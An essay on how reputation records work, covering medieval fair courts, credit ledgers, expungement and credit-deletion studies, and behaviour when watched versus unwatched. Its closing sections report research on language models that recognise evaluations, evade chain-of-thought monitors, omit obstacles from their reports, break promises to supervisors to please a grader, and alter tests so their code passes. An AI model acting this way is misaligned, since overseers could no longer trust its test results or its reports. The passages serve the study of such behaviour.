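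The lack of exclusions is inconclusive, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. The letters do show that traders worried about their reputations and that bad news crossed the sea. Letters therefore met the third condition, that the record spread to people who were not there, but they also gave control of the record to people with many correspondents. The accused lost the chance to hear the charge when it was made. One agent, Musa ben Hisda, did not learn that his employer had believed other men's accusations until an angry letter arrived.

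### A judge with a list

Letters work between people who have friends in common, but many merchants at a large fair are strangers who may never meet again. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked whether a judge with no power to seize anyone's goods could keep such people honest. They had in mind the fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, where Italian and Flemish merchants traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In their model, each deal goes as follows:

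1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. A trader who doesn't ask cannot sue over the deal.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated him can pay to bring a complaint.
4. The judge finds out what happened and awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. If he refuses, the judge adds his name to a permanent list.

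Traders deal honestly only if both have consulted the judge and neither is on the list.

This example uses the payoffs from Friedman and Resnick's model of online names. Two honest traders earn 1 each and two cheats earn 0, while a cheat who meets an honest trader earns 2 and his victim loses 1. Suppose consulting the judge costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5, and damages are 1.5. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 1 extra point but then pays 1.5 in damages. The victim will complain, because he spends 0.5 to get 1.5.

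The cheat pays up only if his future deals at the fair are worth more to him than 1.5. Once on the list, he earns nothing instead of 0.9 per deal after the judge's fee. If he values each deal at 0.8 times the one before, his future deals are worth 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 3.6, so he pays.

If he values each deal at only 0.6 of the one before, his future deals are worth 1.35 to him, which is less than the damages, so he refuses to pay. The victim expects this and won't spend 0.5 on a complaint. Without a complaint the judge has nothing to record, so setting damages this high makes cheating profitable. The judge can fix this by lowering the damages to 1.2, which is still more than the gain from cheating but less than the value of the cheat's future deals. Damages must therefore be at least as large as both the gain from cheating and the cost of complaining, and no larger than the value of those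 future deals.

With suitable parameter values, nobody cheats and the list stays empty. Traders still pay 0.1 to consult it before every deal, because a trader who skipped the check could not sue and would be an easy victim. The record works entirely by deterring cheating, since there are no cheats to screen out.

The judge meets the second and third conditions by keeping the record and passing it on, and he gives traders a reason to meet the fourth by consulting it. The accused gets a hearing, and a cheat who pays damages has a clean record again. The judge also solves Clara's difficulty with image scoring, because he decides who was at fault before he writes anything down. But the list leaves out everything else a neighbour might know, such as whether the debtor was a swindler or had just lost a ship. The system also gives one person a great deal of power. Milgrom and colleagues show that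 a judge who could demand bribes can still have a reason to stay honest if a bribe would cost him later fees.

Historians have found little sign of such a judge. In the traditional account, which Benson takes from the legal historian Harold Berman in *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market* (2010), a body of international commercial law took shape in this period. But Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012) that public authorities, above all the counts of Champagne and their officials, enforced contracts at those fairs. Stephen Sachs studied the records of an English fair in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006) and found that its court was local, belonged to an abbot and applied no uniform merchants' law.

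The model still proves that a record can keep strangers honest even if its keeper cannot use force. But it is poor evidence that medieval merchants relied on such a system, because the officials who judged them could also seize their goods.

### Names that officials could find again

The judge's list is useless if a debtor can return to the next fair as somebody else. This is hardly a problem in a village, where people recognize one another. But a medieval Englishman might be known by his trade at home, as John the miller, and by the name of his village in the next town, and his son might have a different second name.

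*The Production of Legal Identities Proper to States* (Scott, Tehranian and Mathias, 2002) argues that permanent surnames spread largely because governments wanted to identify people for taxes, conscription and the courts. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered families without fixed surnames to take them from a printed catalogue. Officials sent different pages to different towns, so in some towns most people got surnames beginning with the same letter.

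Registers then linked names to births, marriages and deaths. English parishes began keeping them in 1538, and civil registration followed in England and Wales in 1837. People had reasons to want to be registered. Simon Szreter (2007), in *The Right of Registration*, argues that the parish registers helped ordinary people prove their right to an inheritance or to poor relief.

Surnames and registers supply only the first condition, recognition. A register of births doesn't record whether a man pays his debts, but it lets anyone who keeps a record of people's conduct attach it to the right person, as South Korean websites did when they checked users' registration numbers. People lost some of their freedom to start again elsewhere. Control over how people were identified passed from neighbours, who had decided what to call a man, to the clergy and then to the state.

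### Lewis Tappan's ledgers

In the 1830s, New York wholesalers sold goods on credit to country shopkeepers hundreds of miles away, and a shopkeeper in trouble could still move west and start again fairly easily. Lewis Tappan worked in his brother's silk business, which stopped paying its creditors in the panic of 1837, when it owed more than a million dollars. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency in New York to sell wholesalers information about their customers.

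Tappan recruited informants, most of them lawyers, in towns across the country. He usually didn't pay them, but subscribers sent them overdue debts to collect. The informants reported on each shopkeeper's property, debts, habits and character, typically twice a year. Clerks in New York copied the reports into large ledgers. When a subscriber wanted to know about a customer, he came to the office and a clerk read the entry aloud.

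The agency thus identified the shopkeeper, kept a lasting record of him and spread it to strangers who would never visit his town. Subscribers had good reason to act on that record. Tappan thought the agency also deterred dishonesty, which is plausible, since a shopkeeper who knew of it had reason to think somebody in town was reporting on him. But any fall in bad debts could also have come from subscribers refusing credit to risky shopkeepers.

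The subject of a report had no regular way to see or correct it. A lawyer might repeat a rumour, favour a friend or settle a score. Takács and colleagues describe evidence that people judge gossip partly by whether several independent sources agree and how the gossiper is connected to the person concerned. A wholesaler listening to a clerk could check neither, because the agency kept its informants' names secret.

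The ledgers recorded prejudice as well as facts. In *Cutting Out Shylock*, David Gerber (1982) studied the agency's reports on Jewish merchants in Buffalo, New York, and found that informants often treated being Jewish as a reason for distrust in itself. A Jewish merchant could win over customers in his town one at a time, but once an informant's opinion was in the ledger, wholesalers who had never met him could refuse him credit because of it.

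Some people challenged these reports in court. John and Horace Beardsley, shopkeepers in Norwalk, Ohio, sued Tappan over a report that John's wife was about to seek a divorce and that the business might fail. A jury awarded them $10,000 in 1851, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict nineteen years later. By then New York's courts were protecting reports given in confidence to subscribers with an interest in them, so even someone who found out about a false entry would have had difficulty challenging it.

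The entries also became shorter. In 1857 a rival, John Bradstreet, began publishing a book of ratings, and Tappan's successors followed with their own two years later. These books used a few symbols in place of a paragraph about a man's family, drinking and prospects. This removed some of the gossip, but also the explanations that might have excused a late payment.

A company now controlled the record, and it answered to its paying subscribers, not to the people described in the record. Its clerks added new reports below the old ones, so a wholesaler could learn of a shopkeeper's failure years after he had settled with his creditors. The Ju/'hoansi could stop bringing up an old offence, but a ledger entry remained until somebody decided to remove it. Lawmakers later required the removal of entries from some credit and criminal records.

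## Studies of erased records: expungement, credit files and second chances

The main argument for deleting old records is that a permanent bad record leaves an offender little to gain by reform. If everyone in town still hears about the plumber's trick with the pump twenty years later, he loses the same jobs whether or not he has been honest since. The threat of a permanent record can still discipline people who have a good name to lose.

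The main argument against deletion is that customers choosing a plumber would want to know about the pump. If the town banned talk of old offences, they might also become warier of every plumber, which would shift some of the suspicion from him to plumbers who had never cheated anyone.

### When forgetting improves incentives

Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy*, model a law that stops lenders from using records of old defaults. Entrepreneurs borrow repeatedly to pay for risky projects. Some entrepreneurs are riskier than others, but lenders can't see which ones or how hard anyone works.

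A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. A project costs 100, all of it borrowed, and brings in 150 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Eight borrowers in ten are safe and always succeed. The other two are risky, and succeed 90% of the time if they work hard and 60% if they don't. For them, the effort of working hard is equivalent to losing 15. Lenders compete, so they charge just enough to break even.

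Lenders can't tell a risky borrower with a clean record from a safe one. If all the risky borrowers work hard, people with clean records repay 98% of their loans, so lenders charge 102 and a borrower who succeeds keeps 48. Hard work raises a risky borrower's chance of success by 0.3, which is worth 0.3 × 48 = 14.4 to him this year. That is slightly less than the 15 it costs him, so he will work hard only if a default also hurts him later.

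If lenders can use a default forever, defaulting hurts a risky borrower a great deal, so he works hard to avoid it. But he still has a one-in-ten chance of failing each year, and once he fails, every lender knows he is risky. Even a lender who expected him to work hard would then have to charge him 111, leaving him 39 if he succeeded. Working hard raises his chance of success from 60% to 90%, so it would gain him only 0.3 × 39 = 11.7 on average, which is too little to make the effort worthwhile. If he slacks, the lender needs 167 from a project that brings in at most 150, so nobody lends to him again. After ten years, about two thirds of the risky borrowers are shut out, although each could be running projects that gain an average of 20 a year after subtracting the loan and the effort.

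If the law deletes records of defaults immediately, a default has no later consequences for the borrower, so he slacks from the start. His projects then cost 100 and bring in 90 on average.

Now suppose the law deletes a default after one year without credit. A failure costs the borrower the 48 and most of the next year's profit, more than 70 in all. Hard work is therefore worth at least 0.3 × 70 = 21 to him, well above the 15 it costs. He works hard before a default, goes a year without credit, and works hard again when he returns.

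Forgetting weakens a borrower's incentive before a default and strengthens it afterwards, because he again has a reputation to protect. Elul and Gottardi show that some forgetting is best if borrowers are patient enough and slack projects are not too wasteful, but that no lender would choose it voluntarily. In the example, a lender who kept the old files could pick out more of the safe borrowers and charge them less than 102, so the law has to bind every lender. Safe borrowers owe more under this arrangement than the 100 they would owe if lenders could recognise them.

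### How long an old arrest predicts a new one

Hiding an old offence does the next employer little harm if the offence no longer predicts anything. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) used the records of about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to estimate when an offence stops being predictive. For each year after that arrest, they calculated the chance of a new arrest among people who had not yet had one. This chance falls with time and eventually drops to the rate for everyone of the same age.

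For people first arrested at 18, that took 7.7 years after a robbery, 4.3 after an aggravated assault and 3.8 after a burglary. It took longer for people who were younger when first arrested. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2011), the two researchers think employers should ignore the record from then on.

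Former offenders take longer to match people who have never been arrested than to match the general population, which includes many people with arrests. The estimates also come from one state and one year's arrests, and an employer may care about one kind of crime far more than another. Still, the estimates give lawmakers a better basis for a time limit than a round number does.

### Clearing criminal records

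Expungement removes or seals a criminal record so that most employers and landlords cannot see it. J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied its use in Michigan for *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020). At the time, only people with few convictions qualified, and they had to wait five years, apply to a court and persuade a judge. Only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible.

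About 7% of people who obtained an expungement were arrested again within five years, a rate that compares favourably with that of Michigan's population as a whole. Within a year, their wages were more than 22% above their earlier trend, mostly because people without jobs found them and people with very little work found more.

But these people had already stayed out of trouble for years, and a judge had approved each of them. Their low arrest rate shows that clearing their records posed little danger to the public, but not that expungement kept them out of trouble or that those who never applied would have done as well. The wage gain may not be due to expungement either. Someone may apply because he has started looking for work, or because he has just had an unusually bad year, and in either case his wages would probably have risen anyway.

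In *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023) separated people who applied to have their convictions reduced from people who did not. In 2014 California voters reclassified some drug and theft felonies as misdemeanours, which are less serious offences, and let people with old convictions petition for the same change. In San Joaquin County, the public defender's office filed petitions for thousands of people who had not asked, working through its lists largely by surname. So the timing of a person's reduction depended mostly on the first letter of his surname rather than on how his life was going.

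Among 4,967 people who had not asked for the change, the share with any wages did not detectably change, and a rise of more than 3.6 percentage points in the year of the change is unlikely. Another 655 people had probably asked, because the office filed their petitions before its clerks reached their letter. Their employment rate rose 3.7 points, or 12%, from the year before the change to the year of the change. But it had started rising before the change, so anyone studying only these people could easily have attributed the earlier recovery to the petition.

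Agan and colleagues tested whether the people who had not asked were missing out because nobody had told them. They had the public defender's office try to notify about half of nearly 9,000 people, chosen at random, by phone, letter, email and text. The people it tried to reach did no better at finding work than the rest, although the office could confirm contact with only about a quarter of them.

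This is good evidence that the Michigan wage gain is partly due to who applied, but it is a weak test of expungement. The San Joaquin petitions left a misdemeanour on the record. California already barred background-check companies from reporting most convictions more than seven years old, and only about 6% of the people who had not asked had a more recent conviction, so for most of the others an ordinary background check would have looked the same before and after. People with convictions less than four years old seemed to gain, but there were few of them.

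In *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), the same team therefore studied rules that can clear a record completely. For jobs paying under $75,000, federal law stops background-check companies from reporting charges that are more than seven years old and did not lead to a conviction. Maryland applies a similar limit to convictions. A 2018 Pennsylvania law seals non-convictions automatically, and the team compared people whose records the state had sealed with people who missed the first round because they owed fines or fees. None of the three rules raised employment on average.

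Agan and colleagues think this is because the damage happens early. A man with a fresh charge fails to get hired, and two years later employers see a gap in his work history whether or not they can see the charge. Evidence from gig work supports this explanation. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms check criminal records but hardly look at work history, and gig work did increase when records disappeared. In San Joaquin County it rose by 0.4 percentage points from a base of 0.2%.

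The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* responds that the Pennsylvania results cover only non-convictions under an early version of the law, and that the study period included the pandemic. The Initiative campaigns for automatic sealing and helped pay for the research. Its objections are fair for Pennsylvania, but they don't explain the results from Maryland. New Zealand automatically conceals a person's convictions after seven years without a new one. Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum (2025), in *Leaving the Past Behind*, found that this had no effect on whether people had jobs, but raised monthly earnings by 2% among those who did.

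American states have nonetheless adopted automatic clearing quickly. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, lists thirteen states and the District of Columbia with such laws since 2018, most recently Illinois in 2025. Automatic clearing solves the problem of low uptake by including people who did not apply, but the studies give little reason to expect wage gains like Michigan's for them. They may still benefit in ways that tax records do not show, such as finding somewhere to live.

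### Job applications that omit criminal history

A less drastic policy keeps the record but makes employers wait to ask about it. "Ban the box" laws, named after the box that applicants tick if they have a conviction, forbid questions about criminal history on job application forms. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a record and whether his name was distinctively black or white.

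Employers who asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Before ban-the-box laws took effect, white applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. Without access to records, many employers apparently guessed from race who had one, and black applicants with clean records could no longer show that the guess was wrong.

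Agan and Starr conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in convictions, and a rough calculation supports this. Agan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 25% of black men in the United States have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other men. Suppose an employer who can see records calls back 163 applicants without one for every 100 with one. If he could not see records but knew these shares, he would call back about 159 white applicants for every 147 black ones, a gap of 8%. Combined with the 7% gap that already existed, this comes to about 16%, far below the 43% observed.

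Studies of actual employment, rather than callbacks, have reached conflicting results. The Washington Examiner's *Study* describes two early ones. Jennifer Doleac found that black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have jobs after the laws, while Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that the laws helped low-skilled black workers and probably harmed women. The experiment is the best evidence on how employers treat otherwise identical applicants, but it cannot show the overall effect on employment.

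### Credit files

Deletion has clearer effects on credit, probably because lenders often rely on a score calculated automatically from the borrower's file. When a default is deleted from the file, the score changes at once, and the borrower doesn't have to explain the missing years in an interview.

American credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's file after a fixed period of up to ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, found that people's credit scores jumped when a bankruptcy was removed after ten years, and that they got more credit cards with higher limits. Later, their scores fell and they missed more payments than their scores before the removal had predicted. So even a ten-year-old bankruptcy still helped predict missed payments. The result doesn't show whether anyone worked harder to protect a restored reputation, as Elul and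 Gottardi's model predicts, because people with more credit also have more payments to miss.

Removing bankruptcies from credit files can cost society little. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022) estimates that in car loans, removal transfers about $19 million a year to people who were once bankrupt and costs society as a whole about $598,000, or roughly three cents per dollar transferred. The average borrower whose bankruptcy was removed paid about a quarter of a percentage point less in interest.

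In 2012 Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults and two thirds of all borrowers in default, according to *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*. The rule covered people who had defaulted on small amounts. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) predicted each borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted information, to see who would look safer to a bank and who would look riskier.

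Borrowers who looked safer after the deletion borrowed 11.8% more, and those who looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5% because the second group had done most of the borrowing. Apparent risk rose most for poorer borrowers with short credit histories and no defaults. Banks could no longer tell them from poor borrowers who had defaulted, because their files contained little else to set them apart. The policy helped many poor defaulters, but the people it hurt were largely poor people who had paid their debts.

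Deleting records does not necessarily reduce total lending. In 2017 American credit bureaus dropped many public records, such as court judgments over unpaid debts. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that people who lost such a record became slightly more likely to have a credit card or car loan, and that total credit did not detectably change. But some people who had never had such a record lost out here too, because credit among them shifted from groups in which the records had been common to groups in which they had been rare.

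### The European right to erasure

European law gives people some control over what others can find out about their past. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still brought up the notices. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to remove such links from searches for a person's name if the information was no longer relevant, unless the public had a strong enough interest in finding it. The newspaper could keep the notices in its archive, so the ruling only made them harder to find.

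Since 2018, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has let people ask an organisation to erase personal data that it no longer needs or has no legal ground to keep. The organisation can refuse if, for example, it needs the data for journalism, a legal duty or a lawsuit. A dishonest plumber could not use Article 17 to erase every true complaint about him. In March 2025, 32 European data protection authorities began jointly checking how organisations handle these requests.

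In 2023 the Court also limited how long credit agencies may keep records. The German agency SCHUFA kept records of court-ordered debt releases for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. The Court held that a private agency may not keep these records longer than the public register does, because the release is supposed to let people take part in economic life again.

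## Comparisons of watched and unwatched conduct: good image or good character

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia who finds a ring that can make him invisible, so that he leaves no record of what he does. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that an honest man with such a ring would soon do much the same, because people behave justly only when they can't get away with injustice.

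In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argues that people want both to be praised and to deserve praise. Someone who wanted only to be praised would learn to fake virtue and hide his vices. But a person who wants to deserve praise takes little pleasure in getting it for something he didn't do, and can be content to have acted well even if nobody ever finds out.

An honest plumber and a dishonest one who knows that people are watching may have similar reputations. Someone who wants only praise is practicing image management, which means trying to look good to observers rather than behaving well whether or not anyone is watching.

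### How much an audience changes

Experimenters can vary whether other people see what a participant does. In *Does observability affect prosociality?* (2018), Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson pooled 134 results from such experiments. People were more generous and cooperative when observed, but the average correlation was only 0.14. If half of all participants helped, that would correspond to 57% helping when watched and 43% when not. The effect was larger when real people were watching than when something only suggested that they were, and larger when the choice had real consequences.

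On those illustrative figures, about three quarters of the people who help in public would also help in private, which counts against Glaucon's claim. But the private conditions were not much like having Gyges' ring. A student who gives away two pounds in a laboratory knows that the experimenters will see the data, and keeping the money would gain him far less than the throne Gyges took.

People seem to respond to someone who could actually judge them, and a picture of eyes may not be enough to make them more generous. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) studied a university coffee room with an honesty box and found that people paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when a poster showed eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers. This suggested that people react to even the faintest hint of an audience. But *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover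 and colleagues, 2017) combined the experiments on generosity and found no good evidence that such images made people give more, or made them more likely to give anything. The images may still discourage littering and theft, but the coffee-room result is a poor guide to generosity.

Some people will pay to avoid being judged. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave students ten dollars to divide with a stranger, then offered them nine dollars to leave without the stranger ever learning that there had been anything to divide. More than a quarter took the nine dollars. They could have kept all ten by giving nothing, so they gave up a dollar to avoid disappointing someone who would know. Hardly anyone paid to leave when the stranger wasn't going to find out where any money came from.

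Daniel Batson's experiments complicate the comparison between public and private conduct. Batson and colleagues (*In a very different voice*, 1997) asked students to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a second, fictitious student. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull, with no reward. The instructions suggested that tossing a coin would be fair, and the experimenters provided a coin and left the student alone. About half the students tossed it. About nine in ten of those who did gave themselves the better task, though a fair toss would have given it to only about half of them. These students also rated their decision as more moral than did those who took the better task without tossing.

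The groups were small, but later versions found the same pattern, even after the experimenters labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could be confused about who had won. The pattern disappeared when students sat facing a mirror, and the coin then favoured each side about equally. Batson interprets this to mean that people want to appear fair to themselves without making the sacrifices fairness requires, and that the mirror made the difference between appearing fair and being fair harder to ignore. So what someone does alone isn't a pure measure of character either, because he may still be trying to protect his image of himself.

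### The mechanic who wants to look honest

In the examples so far, concern for reputation has done no harm. The students who tossed the coin did no worse than those who didn't, and being watched led people to give more. But *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which a decent person's wish to look decent leaves everyone worse off. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple version of the argument.

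Suppose a mechanic serves a series of customers, each of whom comes once. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one −2, and staying home 0. An honest mechanic shares his customers' gains and losses, while a crooked one replaces every engine. Later customers can look up which repairs he did, but not which ones the cars needed.

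Now suppose an honest mechanic has had a run of dead engines, and one more replacement will convince the town that he is a crook. The next car also needs an engine. If he replaces it, he earns 1 and never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 on this job, but he proves his honesty, because a crook never does tune-ups. He can then expect 1 from every later job. If he values each job at δ times the one before, that future is worth δ/(1 − δ), so he does the wrong repair whenever

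δ/(1 − δ) − 2 > 1,

which means whenever δ is above three quarters.

The customer can work this out before she hires the mechanic. An honest mechanic whom one more engine replacement would ruin will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a crook will replace the engine whatever it needs. Either way she gets the right repair half the time and loses half a point on average, so she stays away however sure she is that he's honest. That means the previous engine replacement was already enough to ruin him, and the customer who brought in that car could reason the same way. The same argument applies to every earlier customer, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even if the whole town started out almost certain that he was honest.

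If the honest mechanic gave no thought to later customers, he would do the right repair, and people would hire him as long as they put the chance of his being a crook below two thirds. His concern for later customers destroys the trade. In the models of Kreps and colleagues and of Friedman and Resnick, such concern pushes people towards the conduct their partners want, but here it pushes the mechanic towards whatever a crook wouldn't do, which may not be the repair the customer needs.

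This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved his honesty. Without that assumption they may hire him occasionally, but the gains to him and his customers still shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient. The result also depends on each customer coming only once. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided if everyone involved has a long-term interest. A taxi company with forty cars, for example, might well keep using a mechanic while it learned whether he was honest.

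Another solution is a supply of mechanics who would do the right repair however it looked. According to Wolitzky, later work by Ely, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found that a very small share of them isn't enough. With the numbers used here, customers can safely hire if they think at least a third of mechanics are like this. That is much higher than the one-in-a-hundred chance of a tit-for-tat player that kept Ruth honest towards Carl for thousands of swaps.

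Real markets are rarely this bleak, but something similar happened when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals shifted towards healthier patients, and that outcomes got worse for sicker ones. A surgeon who turned away a dying man protected his published score, so the score rewarded the wrong decision even though it was accurate.

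### Why sincerity can pay

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that people judge each other's character as well as their actions, whereas Glaucon's argument assumes that they can judge only actions. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a better business partner than someone who works out each time whether he would be caught. If people can recognise the first sort even fairly reliably, they will trust him with jobs where nobody could catch a cheat, and those jobs can make up for the money he loses by passing up safe chances to cheat.

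Observers who choose a reliable partner help themselves, so this works even if they aren't generous. *The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) separates such partner choice from indirect reciprocity, in which someone has to give up her own money to reward a stranger's good deed. People who want to be chosen compete to be more helpful than their rivals, and some of their help may be for show. Roberts and colleagues point out that a large sacrifice isn't enough to make a display honest. A good partner must gain more from the display than she gives up to make it, and a bad partner must not.

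*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses a model to show how refusing to calculate can meet that condition. Suppose a partnership brings a man 1 point a month and has an 80% chance of surviving each month, so it is worth 5 points to him on average. Each month he can cheat, which would end the partnership. Cheating would bring him 2 points nine times in ten and 20 points once in ten. If he checks the amount each month, he will stay honest until he sees the 20, and then cheat. If he never checks, cheating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points on average, less than 5, so he stays honest for good.

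His partner would much prefer a man who doesn't check. If one betrayal would hurt her more than the good months benefit her, she'll leave as soon as she sees him checking, so not checking is then best for him too. This plausibly explains why it's annoying when you ask a friend for a favour and they first want to know exactly how long it will take.

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), participants decided whether to pay to help somebody, and could first check how much helping would cost. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to them. People who helped without checking the cost were entrusted with more money than those who checked and then helped, and they returned more of it. A second experiment gave similar results using how long people took to decide instead of whether they checked the cost.

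But participants were more likely to help without looking when the other player would know whether they had looked, so some of their apparent sincerity was image management. Helping without looking was still evidence of trustworthiness, presumably because agreeing without looking is riskier for someone who plans to back out if the price is high. Partner choice therefore favours trustworthy people, but only as far as their partners can identify them, and it gives everyone else a reason to copy the signs of trustworthiness.

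### Models that recognise a test

A developer who tests a language model has a version of Glaucon's problem. The test measures what the model does when somebody is checking, but the developer needs to know how it will behave unobserved. Many current models write a long chain of thought before answering, and some of these chains contain remarks about being tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, distinguishes verbalized metagaming from oversight gaming. Verbalized metagaming is reasoning in the chain of thought about how the work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Oversight gaming is the narrower case where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A student who wonders what the examiner is looking for is metagaming, and he is gaming oversight if he then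 writes an answer he believes to be wrong because the examiner will like it.

OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. These omissions make the work look better than it was, but they could also come from a habit of writing short reports.

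Recognising a test isn't misconduct, and a model that recognises every test may still behave perfectly well outside them, but its good results are then weaker evidence of good character. Suppose a model of good character passes 95% of tests, while an image manager passes 95% of those it recognises and 50% of the rest. If the image manager recognises a fifth of the tests, it passes 59% overall, and the model of good character is more than 100 times as likely to pass ten in a row. If the image manager recognises nine tenths, it passes about 90%, and the model of good character is less than twice as likely to pass ten in a row. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from the November results and takes level scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. This may be too gloomy, since the models could also be behaving about equally well, but the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

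### Siding with the grader

To find out why a model behaves well, a researcher has to change what it expects the judge to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. During the run, an automatic grader scored the model's outputs, and the software adjusted the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

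The researchers trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other version swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how any model behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate. The researchers needed both versions because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

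Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task that it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

A model that followed its developer's wishes would have broken the promise more often in the first column's cases, where the company's leaders wanted the task done. The late copy broke it far less often in those cases. On another task, where the model had an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, the late copy's behavior again depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, and the early copy's behavior depended on this much less.

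A separate set of experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of task, the influence of the grader's supposed preference grew over the training run. When the documents instead gave users and company leaders conflicting preferences, the balance between the two changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. However, the growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others, and the evidence comes from a single training run of one model. The extra training on invented documents may also have had unintended effects on the copies.

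Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two other models that learned to cheat by altering the tests that graded their code. In one, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. This supports the method, because the results agreed with the impression Redwood's researchers already had that the first model had learned to please graders more thoroughly.

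The late copy of o3 changed its conduct sharply according to what it expected a judge to reward, even though there was no later round in which a bad reputation could hurt it. Training can evidently make a model sensitive to judgment, as needing next year's customers does for a person. But the judge it responded to was the grader, and the supervisor who had been promised something had rather little influence on its conduct.

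### How far the comparison with people goes

The late copy of o3 resembles the person in Smith's account who wants praise without caring whether he deserves it. A model like this produces the same outputs as a well-meaning one as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

The mechanic also has a counterpart among language models. A question about poisons may come from a worried parent. If a model refuses to answer, a grader that checks only for harmful answers will count the refusal as safe, even though the parent gets no help. The grader therefore has to penalise such refusals as well. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately and reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests than its predecessors.

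Frank's reply to Glaucon applies less well to language models. People choose partners whom they have known for years, whose faces they can read, and whose former friends may talk. A grader usually sees one piece of work and scores whatever it can check. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, so its chain of thought may not show whether it stopped to calculate, which is what Jordan and colleagues' participants wanted to know about people. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

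In other ways, researchers can examine a model far better than they can a person. Batson could not test the same student twice with different beliefs about whether God values fairness or raffle tickets. Højmark and colleagues did roughly this with o3 hundreds of times. Researchers can also look inside a model, though only crudely.

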